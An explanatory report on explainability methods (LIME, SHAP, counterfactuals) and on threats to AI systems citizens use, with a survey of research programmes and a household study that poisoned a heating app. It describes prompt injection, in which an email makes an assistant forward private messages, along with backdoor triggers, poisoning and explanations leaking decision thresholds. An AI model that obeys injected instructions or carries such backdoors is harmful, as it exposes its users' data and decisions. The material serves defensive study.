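# Explainability and threat understanding in AI systems that citizens use

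## What do explainability and threat understanding mean?

Explainability in artificial intelligence is the degree to which people can find out why a system behaved as it did. The research field is usually called explainable AI, or XAI. The need for explanations predates that name, and MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, already had a sizeable component for explaining its behaviour (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, 2025). Threat understanding is knowledge of how someone could attack a system, what they would gain and what they would need to do it.

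Explainability and threat understanding both matter in AI systems that members of the public use or are judged by, such as a voice assistant, a chatbot with access to someone's email, a bank's credit score or a benefit office's fraud check. Most people cannot inspect these systems themselves, so they depend on the operator's explanation and on the operator having considered possible attacks.

### Explanations and the people who read them

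An explanation is any output or analysis meant to show why an AI system behaved as it did. It can be a sentence in a refusal letter or a month of laboratory work on a neural network, so it helps to ask who will read it. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) begins its definition of explainability with "Given a certain audience" because it treats clarity as entirely dependent on the reader.

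*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a review of European legal requirements, identifies four audiences for explanations. The affected person wants to know whether a decision was wrong and how to contest it. The operator, such as an official confirming a facial recognition match, has to judge a single output, often in very little time. Engineers want to find faults and improve the model. Auditors, along with regulators and judges, check afterwards whether the system performed properly and lawfully, and they have more time.

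*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) divides the groups differently, using five classes from earlier work by Langer and colleagues: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. The distinction between users and affected parties is worth keeping. The user of a home device is usually also the person it affects, but when a caseworker uses a system to decide on benefits, the claimant lives with the result.

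An explanation that suits one reader can be useless to another. Martens and colleagues give the example of a rejected loan applicant who receives a list of the 100 most important features, when an extra $200 of income alone would have changed the decision. They also distinguish why the system refused an applicant credit from why the applicant is not creditworthy, two questions that applicants tend to confuse. The methods below explain the system's behaviour, and can do so entirely correctly without explaining the applicant's actual finances.

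A clear explanation can still be wrong about the system. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the process that produced the output. In another of the credit examples in Martens and colleagues, a letter cites "employment stability" when the model never used it, so the explanation is readable but not faithful.

### How the main kinds work

Many methods produce a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its share in the output. The simplest is the gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to each input, which measures how much the output changes when that input changes slightly. Computing it directly requires access to a differentiable model.

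LIME explains a model's output for a single case, and it needs only the ability to send the model inputs and read its outputs. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the program makes many altered copies of the case (for a text, copies with random words missing), runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. The fit balances how closely the linear model matches the model being explained near the case against how complicated the linear model is, and the designer can cap the number of features so that a person can read the result. The explanation holds only for inputs close to the case. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model being explained is highly non-linear even for those inputs, a faithful linear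 explanation may not exist.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The calculation starts from the model's average output, reveals the features of the case one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages those changes over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that only one attribution of this additive form has three properties together. The numbers add up to the actual output. A missing feature gets zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present, that feature's number does not fall. Exact calculation is hard because the number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature, so most software approximates by sampling. As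 a result, two runs with different random seeds can produce different lists of important features.

A counterfactual explanation is an input similar to the original that would have received a different decision. A program finds it by searching for the smallest edit to the original that changes the decision. Influence functions estimate how an output would shift if one training record had counted for slightly more or less.

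Researchers can also look inside the model. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, including the features and computations that produce its outputs. A typical analysis records the activity of the network's units on many inputs, looks for patterns that track some concept, and then alters those patterns to see whether the output changes. (The word has other uses. The security literature often keeps it for models simple enough to read directly, such as a small decision tree.)

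Finally, a language model can write out its reasons before or after it answers. It generates them word by word, like any other text. This process does not guarantee that the reasons match the computation behind the answer, so their faithfulness needs to be tested.

### A worked example: the benefit office

Consider an imaginary benefit office that scores every claim with the rule

s = 0.5a + 0.2b − 0.3c − 1

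and flags the claim for investigation when s is above 0. Here a is the income discrepancy in hundreds of euros a month, b is the number of changes to the claim in a year, and c is the number of years with the current employer. One claimant has a discrepancy of 400 euros, five changes and two years in her job. Her score is 2.0 + 1.0 − 0.6 − 1 = 1.4, and the office flags her.

The gradient is the three weights, (0.5, 0.2, −0.3). She learns that another 100 euros of discrepancy would add 0.5 points and another year in the job would subtract 0.3. Because the rule is linear, every other claimant would get the same three numbers. LIME would also recover them if run on the raw figures with no limit on the number of features.

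SHAP compares the claimant with the population. In a linear model with independent features, each feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the claimant's value for that feature and the population average.

| Feature | Claimant | Average | Weight | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income discrepancy (hundreds of euros a month) | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Changes to the claim in a year | 5 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
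| Years with current employer | 2 | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The average score is 1.0 + 0.6 − 0.3 − 1 = 0.3, and 0.3 + 1.0 + 0.4 − 0.3 gives back her 1.4. (The formula that Lundberg and Lee print for linear models starts from the constant, here −1, and would not add up to her score, so this calculation starts from the average output, the base value they use elsewhere in the paper.) She can see that the income discrepancy raised her score the most and that her time in the job lowered it. However, SHAP values measure her distance from the average, and a claim with average figures is already above the threshold, so the office would still flag her if all three of her SHAP values were zero. The attribution therefore explains why her score is unusually high but does not show her how to get below the threshold.

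That is what the counterfactual is for. To find the nearest unflagged point, divide her score by the sum of the squared weights: 1.4 / (0.25 + 0.04 + 0.09) = 3.68. Then move each feature by 3.68 times its weight, in the direction that lowers the score:

- a = 4 − 1.84 = 2.16
- b = 5 − 0.74 = 4.26
- c = 2 + 1.11 = 3.11

The score there is 0, which the office does not flag. This counterfactual is poor advice, because nobody makes 4.26 changes to a claim and she cannot speed up her years of service. One restricted to income would be more useful to her. If the discrepancy were 120 euros and everything else stayed the same, the score would be exactly 0.

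"Nearest" also depends on the units. If the office recorded the discrepancy in single euros, the same calculation would give about 399.95 euros, 2.85 changes and 5.23 years, so the advice would hardly involve her income. The same claimant would get completely different advice under the same rule. Whoever designs the explanation chooses the units, and she would never see that choice.

The remaining kinds of explanation add less here. Influence functions would need the past cases the office used to estimate its weights, and could show that a handful of old investigations had pushed up the weight on changes. The rule has no internals to examine beyond three weights and a constant. A chatbot on the office's website might write "We selected your claim because of irregularities in your income." This happens to fit the arithmetic, but the chatbot could produce the same sentence if the rule used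 her postcode instead.

### Threat models and attacks

A threat model specifies what is to be protected, from whom, and what that attacker knows and can do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to make a system unavailable, make it give wrong outputs, or extract private information. Capabilities range from controlling some of the training data to only being able to send queries. Knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker knows everything about the system, to "black-box", where the attacker knows almost nothing about it and uses the same interface as everyone else.

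Explanations blur that scale. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a common title for security reviews), point out that researchers use "black-box" both for a service that returns only a yes or no and for one that returns a full gradient with every answer. The model's parameters are secret in both cases, but an attacker learns far more from the gradient. Oksuz et al. also want a threat model to distinguish the person sending the query, the person whose record it concerns, and the adversary. At the benefit office, one dishonest claimant might fill all three roles, or the adversary might be a stranger who has got hold of an honest claimant's letter.

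A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can influence the system or learn from it. The office's attack surface includes the claim form, the archive of old cases, the web portal and the explanations the office sends out.

Some attacks happen while the model is learning. Poisoning means corrupting training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. Someone with access to the archive could plant closed cases in which large income discrepancies turned out to be innocent, and the weight of 0.5 would shrink at the next update. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger is present, for instance a score that drops whenever a particular employer code appears on the form. Vassilev and colleagues note that a backdoor attacker usually has to tamper with both the training data and the input that carries the trigger.

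Other attacks target a finished system. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that a model misjudges it. Well-known examples include altered stop signs that image classifiers read as speed limit signs. Prompt injection affects assistants built on language models. An attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads, and the model follows them. For example, text in an email can make the recipient's assistant forward private messages to the sender. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, and they also use "prompt injection" for hostile text that a user types in directly.

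The remaining attacks are used to obtain information. Model extraction is building a copy of a model from its answers. Membership inference is working out whether a person's record was in the training data. If that data is a file of past fraud investigations, this reveals that the person was investigated. Model inversion is reconstructing private data from a model's outputs or explanations.

### Reliability, security and resilience

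People often say "safe" or "robust" when they mean reliable, secure or resilient. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the institute is now revising, follows an international standard in defining reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. In practice, that means ordinary conditions. Security is the ability to withstand an adversary, and resilience is the ability to return to normal function after something goes wrong. NIST counts resilience as part of security, but distinguishing them is useful because the evidence for each is different.

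A voice assistant that transcribes its owner correctly every morning is reliable, but it is not secure if a voice from the television can make it unlock the front door. Its record of correct transcriptions would not reveal this weakness. Likewise, the benefit office could measure its error rate on thousands of honest claims and learn very little about how it would handle a claimant who knows the rule. Whether the voice assistant is resilient depends on whether the owner can find out what happened, disconnect the door lock and restore the old settings.

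### Why pair the two goals, and why they pull apart

The argument for studying explanations and threats together is that a defender cannot protect behaviour nobody understands. An operator needs some idea of what a system normally responds to in order to see that someone has subverted it. NIST says that it is difficult to tell whether an opaque system is secure, and harder still to keep telling as the system changes, although transparency alone does not make a system secure.

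Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort online discussion posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it reached 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. Using LIME, an explanation method, they found that its predictions rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This problem was not visible from the accuracy figure. An engineer who sees the explanation learns that the classifier will fail on posts without those headers, and that anyone could sway it by adding one of those words to a post. In *SoK*, a review of explanation methods in security work, Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that understanding a model's predictions can show the weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

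The argument depends on the explanations being right, and the same review gives reason to doubt that they are. Bhusal and colleagues ran several methods on one suspicious sequence of system log entries. Three of them ranked the first entry as the most important, while others counted it as evidence against the alarm. A security expert they interviewed thought it should not have ranked high. This is only one sequence and one expert, but a defender using only one of those methods would not have known that the methods disagreed. Some defences, such as limiting the number of queries, also work without any explanation of the model.

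It is also not settled whether making an AI system more explainable helps it resist attacks, or the reverse. Vassilev and colleagues list a trade-off between explainability and robustness to attack. Bhusal and colleagues cite research in which training a model to resist attacks also made its explanations more concise and stable. Both could be true for different models and methods.

The tension that concerns the public most is that what informs a user also informs an attacker. Oksuz and colleagues write that explanations are useful because they reveal structure beyond the bare decision, but "the same structure can become an attack surface." The overlap is closest for counterfactual explanations. In their survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), Baniecki and Biecek note that these are closely related to adversarial examples, the altered inputs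 used in evasion, but differ from them in purpose. For example, if a bank tells an applicant that an income above $3,000 would have secured the loan, it helps her but also reveals its threshold.

If the benefit office tells a claimant that a discrepancy of 120 euros would clear them, an honest claimant can look for the error in their records, but a dishonest one can adjust their declared income until the gap is 120 euros. The office can partly control how much it reveals. A letter that names the income discrepancy as the main reason reveals little that a cheat could not have guessed, while the figure of 120 euros gives him a target. The gradient would give him every weight, which is most of what he needs to rebuild the rule. SHAP values would let anyone who already knew the weights and averages work out the claimant's own figures.

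## Which research programmes have joined the two goals?

Since 2019, public funders in the United Kingdom and the European Union have repeatedly included explainability and AI security in the same programme. One team of researchers gave people explanations to help them notice attacks, but most others worked on the two goals separately or pursued only one.

### The British programme

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) funds much of the computing research in British universities. Before a call planned for July 2019, EPSRC announced that it wanted four to six projects on both AI and cybersecurity, and that it expected applied work involving social scientists and user communities. The programme became "Security for all in an AI enabled society". In a talk of the same name, Lucas Cordeiro and Mustafa Mustafa of the University of Manchester put the funding at £7,025,040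 for four projects at eleven universities.

Half of the programme's topic list covers protecting AI systems, and the other half covers using AI to protect other things. EPSRC put explainable AI in the first half, alongside understanding attacks and defences, detecting degraded behaviour, and data supply chains, so it counted explainability as part of security. The list did not specify how a project should combine the topics, and the four projects combined them in quite different ways.

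CHAI (Cyber Hygiene in AI enabled domestic life) is the most direct attempt to join the two goals. The public grant record, *CHAI* from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), contrasts attacks on smart devices with phishing. A fraudulent email often looks odd, and most people have heard some advice about what to do with one. Designers make smart thermostats minimal and seamless, so a thermostat under attack gives its owner far fewer signs. There is also no equivalent advice. The CHAI researchers planned to use explanations as diagnostic information. If a thermostat shows why it turned the heating on at three in the morning, the resident may notice that the reason makes no sense.

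They also planned to work out which protective steps are worth a resident's time, mental effort and money, and to train people in them. They chose social housing because landlords there install chatbots and smart thermostats that tenants have no control over, and many tenants lack the digital skills to respond to a breach.

The team built a smart heating application called Squid. Residents can enter their own schedules, see at once what a change costs or saves, read explanations and look for signs of an attack. A companion tool guides them through diagnosing attacks on Squid's AI. Cordeiro and Mustafa report that researchers at University College London ran a training experiment with ten households. The University of Bristol lists a 2025 paper from the project on attacks in AI-enabled homes. Other outputs include a testbed for trying explanations on non-experts, a framework for choosing security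 measures in smart homes, three workshops for tenants in London community centres, and evidence to a parliamentary inquiry into connected technology. The grant record gives the impact of both software tools as "None yet". That entry was made while the experiments were still running, so it is not an assessment of the tools, but the record contains no evidence of anyone using them outside the project.

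SAIS (Secure AI assistantS), at King's College London and Imperial College London, worked on voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri, which Cordeiro and Mustafa say have 7 million daily users in the UK. Its researchers set out to specify how a secure assistant should behave, prove mathematically that it does, and monitor it in use. They also studied the assistants' users. Cordeiro and Mustafa mention transparency as one of the public concerns behind the project, but its stated goal is security.

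### AISEC and the Vehicle language

AISEC (AI Secure and Explainable by Construction) brought together Heriot-Watt, Strathclyde and Edinburgh universities. The University of Edinburgh's *AISEC* dates the project from September 2020 to December 2024 and lists two EPSRC awards totalling £838,344. Heriot-Watt University's *The AISEC project* describes an approach that goes from "policy" to "property". Engineers start with a requirement in words, such as a law, a safety standard or a company rule, translate it into a precise statement about the system, and develop the system so that the statement holds.

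For example, the imaginary benefit office flags any claim with s above 0, where s = 0.5a + 0.2b − 0.3c − 1 (a is the income discrepancy in hundreds of euros, b the number of changes to the claim, and c the years in the job). If the office adopts a policy that nobody with a discrepancy of 100 euros or less should face an investigation, the property to check is that s is never above 0 when a is between 0 and 1, for any b from 0 to 5 and any c of 0 or more. The property is false because a claimant with a = 1, b = 5 and c = 0 scores 0.5 + 1.0 − 0 − 1 = 0.5, and the office flags her. If the policy covers only people with at most two changes, the highest possible score is 0.5 + 0.4 − 0 − 1 = −0.1, so the property holds for every such claim. Tests on past cases could not establish this, because they leave out claims that nobody has filed.

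With a linear rule, anyone can find the worst case by hand. The inputs to a neural network interact in complicated ways, so engineers use programs called verifiers, which either prove the property or, in many cases, return a counterexample. AISEC's main tool, Vehicle, is a language for writing such properties. According to Cordeiro and Mustafa, it lets people state properties in a user-friendly form, supports training a network towards them, passes them to existing verifiers, and lets engineers use the result in a proof about a larger system that contains the network.

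A counterexample serves both goals because it shows an engineer a weak point and a specific input that produces it. A proven property shows an auditor something the system cannot do, but it helps the claimant less. Knowing that the system never flags people with small discrepancies does not explain why it flagged her. "Explainable" in AISEC's title therefore means something closer to "specified in terms that people can read".

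A proof also covers only the properties someone thought to specify. The backdoor that lowers the score for a particular employer code would pass the check above, because that property only rules out scores that are too high.

### EnnCore and the code around the network

EnnCore (End-to-End Conceptual Guarding of Neural Architectures) was a project at Manchester and Liverpool, and Manchester's Centre for Digital Trust and Society lists £1.72 million of UKRI funding for it. In *EnnCore*, Manino, Carvalho and colleagues treat safety, transparency and robustness as one security problem. University of Liverpool's *EnnCore* proposes that explanation methods would help end-users specify security constraints and diagnose risks, and verification would then guarantee that the network meets those constraints. At the benefit office, an explanation might show that the network responds to the employer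 code, an official could write a rule against that, and a verifier could check whether the network follows it.

EnnCore's researchers also wanted to verify the program that runs the network, which most earlier work had ignored. A proof about an idealised network may not hold for the real one, because a computer rounds numbers and the surrounding code has bugs. Once another tool has converted a neural network into the programming language C, Manchester's verification platform, ESBMC, can search for inputs or sequences of steps that break a stated property.

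Cordeiro and Mustafa's most concrete results are about repairing code. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, write 1,000 short C programs of 10 to 50 lines, which ESBMC then checked. When ESBMC found a fault, the researchers gave the model the code and the violated property, asked for a corrected version, and ran the check again. Within three rounds, this fixed 80% of the buffer overflows (writing past the end of the memory set aside) and dereference failures (following an invalid memory address). Attackers can exploit both kinds of fault. The programs were very short and the model is now old, so the 80% is weak evidence of how well the method would work today on software of realistic size.

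This security work was useful but only loosely connected to explanations. A language model read the verifier's report. Papers in EnnCore's *End-to-End Conceptual Guarding of Neural Architectures* include a survey of safety in large language models, a method for compressing networks using counterexamples, and a private billing scheme for households that trade energy. The plan also covered interpretability methods and case studies in health and energy. Cordeiro and Mustafa give no figures on whether an explanation helped anyone write a better security constraint or spot a risk. That part of EnnCore would have tested the two goals together.

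### Parallel strands in European projects

SPATIAL is a European project on AI in cybersecurity products. TU Delft, which coordinates it, says the project has €5 million in funding for 12 partners in eight countries. The university names two problems. Bias, privacy breaches and poisoning can occur while the model is being trained, and people cannot see how the finished model works.

*Security and Privacy Accountable Technology Innovations, Algorithms, and machine Learning*, an entry in CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists explainability and resilience under different objectives. Verification tools are meant to provide transparency and explainability, while separate platforms and standards are meant to make training and deployment more resilient. The other objectives are adoption guidelines, teaching modules for engineers, and a framework for communicating with users, developers and security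 providers. TU Delft calls the results a stepping-stone and expects much research will still be needed. Neither the CORDIS entry nor TU Delft's page gives a measured result, such as whether the transparency tools helped anyone detect a poisoned model.

*Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (August 2023) is the agenda of ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, a research network. It starts from threat modelling, on the grounds that nobody can properly define "robust" or "private" without first stating the threat. The first of its three grand challenges covers robustness to attack, the second is private collaborative learning, and the third is human oversight, which includes interpretability. Robustness and oversight also have different test cases, with self-driving cars and the detection of malicious Android apps for robustness, and robotics and multimedia for oversight.

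ELSA's agenda lists as an unanswered question whether robustness requirements improve or reduce a model's explainability. It reports known tensions between privacy and fairness, robustness and fairness, and robustness and privacy, but none that involve explainability. It also warns that security evaluations usually test an AI component in isolation from the rest of the system. Such an evaluation would leave out the page or letter that delivers the explanation, even though an attacker can read it.

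Sec4AI4Sec is a project from a 2022 cybersecurity call. According to its CORDIS entry, software containing AI faces new threats, particularly where fairness or explainability matters. That is a reason to protect explanations as well as to produce them. However, the project's trial settings are 5G networks, aviation and the assessment of third-party software, which are all fairly remote from the systems that citizens deal with directly.

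### What the EU calls asked for

Recent EU calls for proposals rarely require both explainability and threat understanding. CORDIS's *Security of robust AI systems*, a 2023 call, covers adversarial machine learning, data poisoning and possible certification schemes, but does not mention explainability.

The 2024 call had both goals in its title, but a project that addressed just one was fully eligible. Ideal-ist's *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)*, a copy of the official text kept by a network of national advisers, calls for a contribution to "one of the following outcomes". The first is better robustness, performance and reliability, and the second is better explainability, accountability and transparency. Teams could pursue both, and the rest of the text discusses them together. *Explainable & Robust AI*, a presentation by Dham, an adviser at the EU's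 delegation to India, lists both outcomes but does not mention that one was enough.

The scope text on CORDIS describes a robust system as one that works in real-world conditions and can recognise when it has reached its limits. The text includes "safe and secure" interaction between people and machines as a goal, but it never mentions attackers. In the terms of the previous section, the call is mostly about reliability. Researchers could achieve both outcomes without learning what happens when someone tries to deceive the system.

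The Ideal-ist page lists 131 proposals, of which 92 passed the quality threshold. Those 92 requested €673 million from a budget of €15 million. The Commission retained three for funding, and the cut-off was 15 points, the maximum score. Given this competition, applicants may well have thought it wiser to address one goal very well.

The 2026 call on "Enhancing the Security, Privacy and Robustness of AI Models and Systems", known as SecureAI, focuses on attackers. The official page of the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre (2026) lists a budget of €21.2 million and four outcomes: resistance to manipulation, defences against new kinds of attack, detection of poisoning and backdoors, and privacy technology. Transparency appears once, in a request for "synergies with leading efforts on AI transparency", and none of the four outcomes depends on it. RVO's *Horizon Europe*, a guide from the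 Dutch enterprise agency, gives the expected number of projects as four or five, each lasting about three years. The call closed on 15 September 2026. The EU has up to five months to inform applicants, so the results could take until February 2027.

Projects already under way show a similar division. In June 2026 the European Health and Digital Executive Agency (HaDEA), which manages many of them, presented six in *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026). Of these, TRUMAN comes closest to joining the two goals. Its researchers are developing defences against attacks on security, privacy and fairness, studying how those defences affect people, and looking for ways to explain the technology and its risks to them. They plan trials in finance, healthcare, marketing and IT security. Explaining a system's risks to someone does not tell them why it refused them a loan,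 however, and it is unclear how much TRUMAN will try to explain such decisions.

AIXPERT, another of the six, is building a platform meant to make different AI models explainable, accountable and robust. Its test areas include recruitment and healthcare. HaDEA's description of the project does not mention attacks. FAITH is developing a general method for assessing trustworthiness. The remaining three work on brain-inspired networks, collaboration between people and AI, and models of physical systems. HaDEA's article describes aims and planned trials for all six but reports no results.

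### Separate programmes in the United States

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pursued the two goals in separate programmes. Its XAI programme funded research on explaining machine learning to the people who use it. Its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) funded defences against attacks such as evasion and poisoning. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, had a programme on backdoors called TrojAI.

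Keeping the two goals separate has advantages. A programme with one goal can choose one clear measure, such as how well users predict what a system will do or how accurate it remains after an attack, and compare every team on it. Joint experiments, such as CHAI's with ten households, tend to be small and hard to compare. The drawback is that no team has to check whether an explanation method could help an attacker.

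### The 2026 UKRI call on explainable AI

UKRI returned to explainability in August 2026 with an EPSRC-led call. UKRI's *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* offers up to £10 million over two years for speculative research that could bring "a step change" in how explainable future systems are. UKRI's *Equality Impact Assessment* describes the call as a pilot with about 20 grants. UKRI will pay 80% of each project's full cost, up to £482,000. The deadline is 20 October 2026, and projects start on 1 February 2027. Applicants review each other's proposals during November, so UKRI cannot make awards before then.

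Security is a very small part of the UKRI call. National security appears once, in the background, in a list of high-stakes settings with healthcare, finance and public decision-making. Applicants must also answer questions about investment-security law and export licences, but those rules protect the research itself from theft and misuse. The five example areas are explaining outputs, interpretability, examining the steps a system takes, building systems to be explainable from the start, and measuring uncertainty. None is about attacks on an AI system or its explanations. UKRI says the list is illustrative, so a team could propose work on explanations under attack, but UKRI does not encourage such work in the call.

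The funders have also changed the kind of research they want. In 2019 EPSRC wanted applied projects that involved user communities. In 2026 UKRI welcomes interdisciplinary work but will not fund proposals that are mostly social science, law, policy or ethics, or that continue existing projects. Either restriction would make it hard to get funding for a larger version of the CHAI household study.

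### Three ways of joining the goals

Programmes join the two goals most closely when they test both in one experiment, in which someone uses an explanation while the system is under attack. Others run parallel work packages, with one group working on explanations and another on attacks. The loosest connection is between projects that share a title but may each pursue only one goal. Several calls and programmes do not join the goals at all.

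| How the goals meet | Programmes and calls |
|---|---|
| One experiment tests both | CHAI |
| Parallel work | SAIS, AISEC, EnnCore, SPATIAL (€5 million), the ELSA agenda, TRUMAN |
| Shared title only | "Explainable and Robust AI", 2024 (€15 million) |
| Security alone, or nearly so | "Security of robust AI systems", 2023; SecureAI, 2026 (€21.2 million); Sec4AI4Sec; GARD |
| Explainability alone | UKRI's explainable AI call, 2026 (up to £10 million); XAI |

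Parallel work can go wrong even when each team does its job well. Suppose one team designs the benefit office's letters to tell claimants that a discrepancy of 120 euros would have cleared them. Another team tests the scoring rule against an attacker who sees only whether the office flags a claim. Both teams could report success, but the second team's threat model would be wrong because a real attacker can also read the letter.

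Some of these placements are debatable. EnnCore would be in the top row if its researchers had carried out their plan to test whether explanations help people diagnose security risks. AISEC uses the written property for both security and readability, which connects the two more tightly than separate work packages under one grant. It is in the second row because a property describes what a system must always do, while an explanation has to show why the system acted as it did in a particular case.

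## Can explanations help users notice an attack?

CHAI's household experiment comes closest to a direct test. In early 2023 the researchers fitted an AI-controlled radiator valve in ten English homes, showed the residents why it chose each temperature, and then attacked it. The residents noticed most of the attacks but were much worse at telling one kind from another. It is unclear how much the explanations helped them, because a cold room could also have alerted them to an attack.

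Two papers describe the experiment. *Doing cybersecurity at home* (Vasalou, Benton and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on how the households dealt with the attacks. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (McAreavey, Liu and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on what they made of the explanations. Loukas (2023) gave further counts in a talk, *Cyber Hygiene in AI-enabled domestic life*. Some of these differ from the counts in the papers, including the number of participants, which is 18 in the papers and 19 in the talk.

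### How Squid explained its settings

Squid, the team's heating app, controlled a single radiator. Its designers assumed that people accept a cooler room when energy is expensive. For each of five profiles (nights, mornings, weekdays, evenings and weekends), the app learned a straight line:

target temperature = preferred temperature if energy were free − price sensitivity × price

Every profile started at 22°C with a sensitivity of 0.245 degrees per penny. At the study's average price of 12.5 pence per kilowatt-hour, the target was 22 − 3.06 = 18.9°C, which the app rounded to 19. When a resident chose a different temperature, Squid kept to it for an hour and used it as new training data. Under the update rule McAreavey and colleagues give, the first correction at that price would move the target about 37% of the way towards the resident's choice.

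Because each profile had only two numbers, the team could show residents the model itself instead of an approximation such as LIME. A log described each change in a sentence. According to one entry in Loukas's slides, the target was 11°C because the price was 8.65 pence, the Nights profile was active, and that profile had a very high price sensitivity and a preferred temperature of 16.23°C. A chart showed the line for each profile, and a gauge showed the price sensitivity, with a red zone at each end for unusual values. Residents who wanted more detail could open a page of four interactive charts, which also showed how uncertain the model was.

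These explanations were faithful, since they showed the numbers Squid used. They were also about as simple as explanations of a learning system can be.

### The three attacks

The households had three weeks to get used to Squid (one had two), then four weeks of attacks. Each household experienced six attacks, two of each kind, and all of them lowered the heating.

In the simple poisoning attack, the researchers entered 40 false settings in 20 minutes, alternating between 7.5°C and 10°C. If a profile was still at its starting values and the price was 12.5 pence, the update rule would change the line from 22 − 0.245 × price to roughly 18.6 − 0.76 × price. The target temperature would fall from 19°C to about 9°C and stay low until someone reset the profile. The log showed the false settings as if the resident had made them.

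The stealthy poisoning attack used the same settings, spread over an hour, but the researchers hid the false entries from the log. The line and the gauge still showed the damage. As this attack illustrates, someone who can alter a system may be able to alter its explanations too, so the team put its diagnostic tool in a separate application.

Price manipulation was an evasion attack and did not harm the model. The researchers tripled the energy prices that Squid received in every home at once, for five hours. If the true price was 12.5 pence, Squid would receive 37.5 pence and set the temperature to 13°C for a profile with the starting values, and the log would list the high price as the reason. That explanation is faithful because the price did produce the setting, but it cannot show that the price is false. A resident could have worked that out only by knowing what energy normally cost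 or that the tariff was capped at 35 pence.

The team left out attacks on privacy because a non-expert would have seen no sign of them. It also left out attacks that make a system unavailable, because residents could not have told them from an ordinary fault. The results therefore apply only to attacks with visible or physical effects.

### A diagnostic tool built from a truth table

The team listed the signs each cause should produce to help residents identify an attack. The table below gives the four diagnostic signs from Loukas's version.

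| Cause | Resident recognises all entries | Dramatic price change | Several recent entries by the resident | Large shift in preferred temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple poisoning | No | No | No | Yes |
| Price manipulation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Stealthy poisoning | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Resident's own rapid changes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

(Loukas's label for the third sign is "several recent user entries". The "No" for simple poisoning makes sense only if false entries do not count.)

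Three of the signs are enough to separate the four causes. A dramatic price change means price manipulation. If the price is normal but the log contains entries that nobody in the household made, the cause is simple poisoning. If the residents recognise everything in the log and have been changing the temperature a lot themselves, there was no attack. If they recognise everything but have not been changing the temperature a lot, the likely cause is stealthy poisoning.

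The tool presented such checks as four or five questions, with pictures of where to look in Squid. When the answers pointed to an attack, the resident saw a one-minute video about it and advice on what to do. The right response was to reset the affected profile for either kind of poisoning, and to switch to manual control for price manipulation until the attack ended.

Before the attacks began, each household had a 30-minute training session with a live demonstration of simple poisoning. The trainers mentioned that other attacks could look different but did not demonstrate any.

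### Noticing

According to Loukas, the households noticed 47 of the 60 attacks. The breakdown in Vasalou and colleagues gives the same total (all 20 simple poisonings, 19 of the 20 stealthy ones and 8 of the 20 price manipulations), although their paper elsewhere mentions 48 correct diagnoses. Five households raised eight false alarms. Loukas counted 212 other days with no attack and no suspicion, so there was roughly one false alarm for every 27 such days. He reported an F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, of 0.86, but his counts give 0.82.

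The log was the residents' main source of evidence. During the first three weeks they ranked it among the features they used least, but once the attacks began, many used it more than anything except the main control panel. They mostly scanned it for settings they had not made. This works very well against simple poisoning but fails against the other two attacks. The gauge could make up for this. Debora (the papers use pseudonyms) caught a stealthy attack because the gauge looked wrong even though the log looked normal.

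Residents also had clues unrelated to the explanations. Seven participants relied on the room feeling cold. The valve buzzed more often during poisoning attacks, but the sound didn't help in four of the ten homes.

Price manipulation was the hardest to notice, partly because twelve participants checked only the temperature. Several said they had no idea what a normal price was. The prices were also simulated from 2019 figures and didn't affect anyone's bill. People who were paying those prices might have watched them more closely, so the figure of 8 in 20 could underestimate how many would notice the manipulation.

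The explanation could also make this attack look normal. Maya noticed a very low setting, saw the high price and concluded that "it's the logic of the AI, basically". McAreavey and colleagues quote this remark as part of a successful detection, while Vasalou and colleagues quote it to show how a high price made the cold seem plausible. The remark fits the second reading better. In either case, understanding Squid correctly was not enough, because the system was responding correctly to a false price.

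Maya is also the clearest example of a user helped by an explanation. She suspected an attack when the target fell to 15°C, then checked the chart and saw that her profile should produce 15°C at about 30 pence. There had been no attack. The check was sensible, but it would also have missed a real price manipulation, because the target would still have matched the false price on the chart.

Three participants pushed the gauge into the red through their normal heating habits, and two of them still used red as their main sign of an attack. The upper red zone began at the sensitivity that would bring the target down to 12.2°C at the maximum price. That is 0.28 degrees per penny for someone who prefers 22°C, but 0.19 for someone who prefers 19°C, which is below the value that every profile started with. A person who liked a cooler room could therefore get a warning that looked like poisoning.

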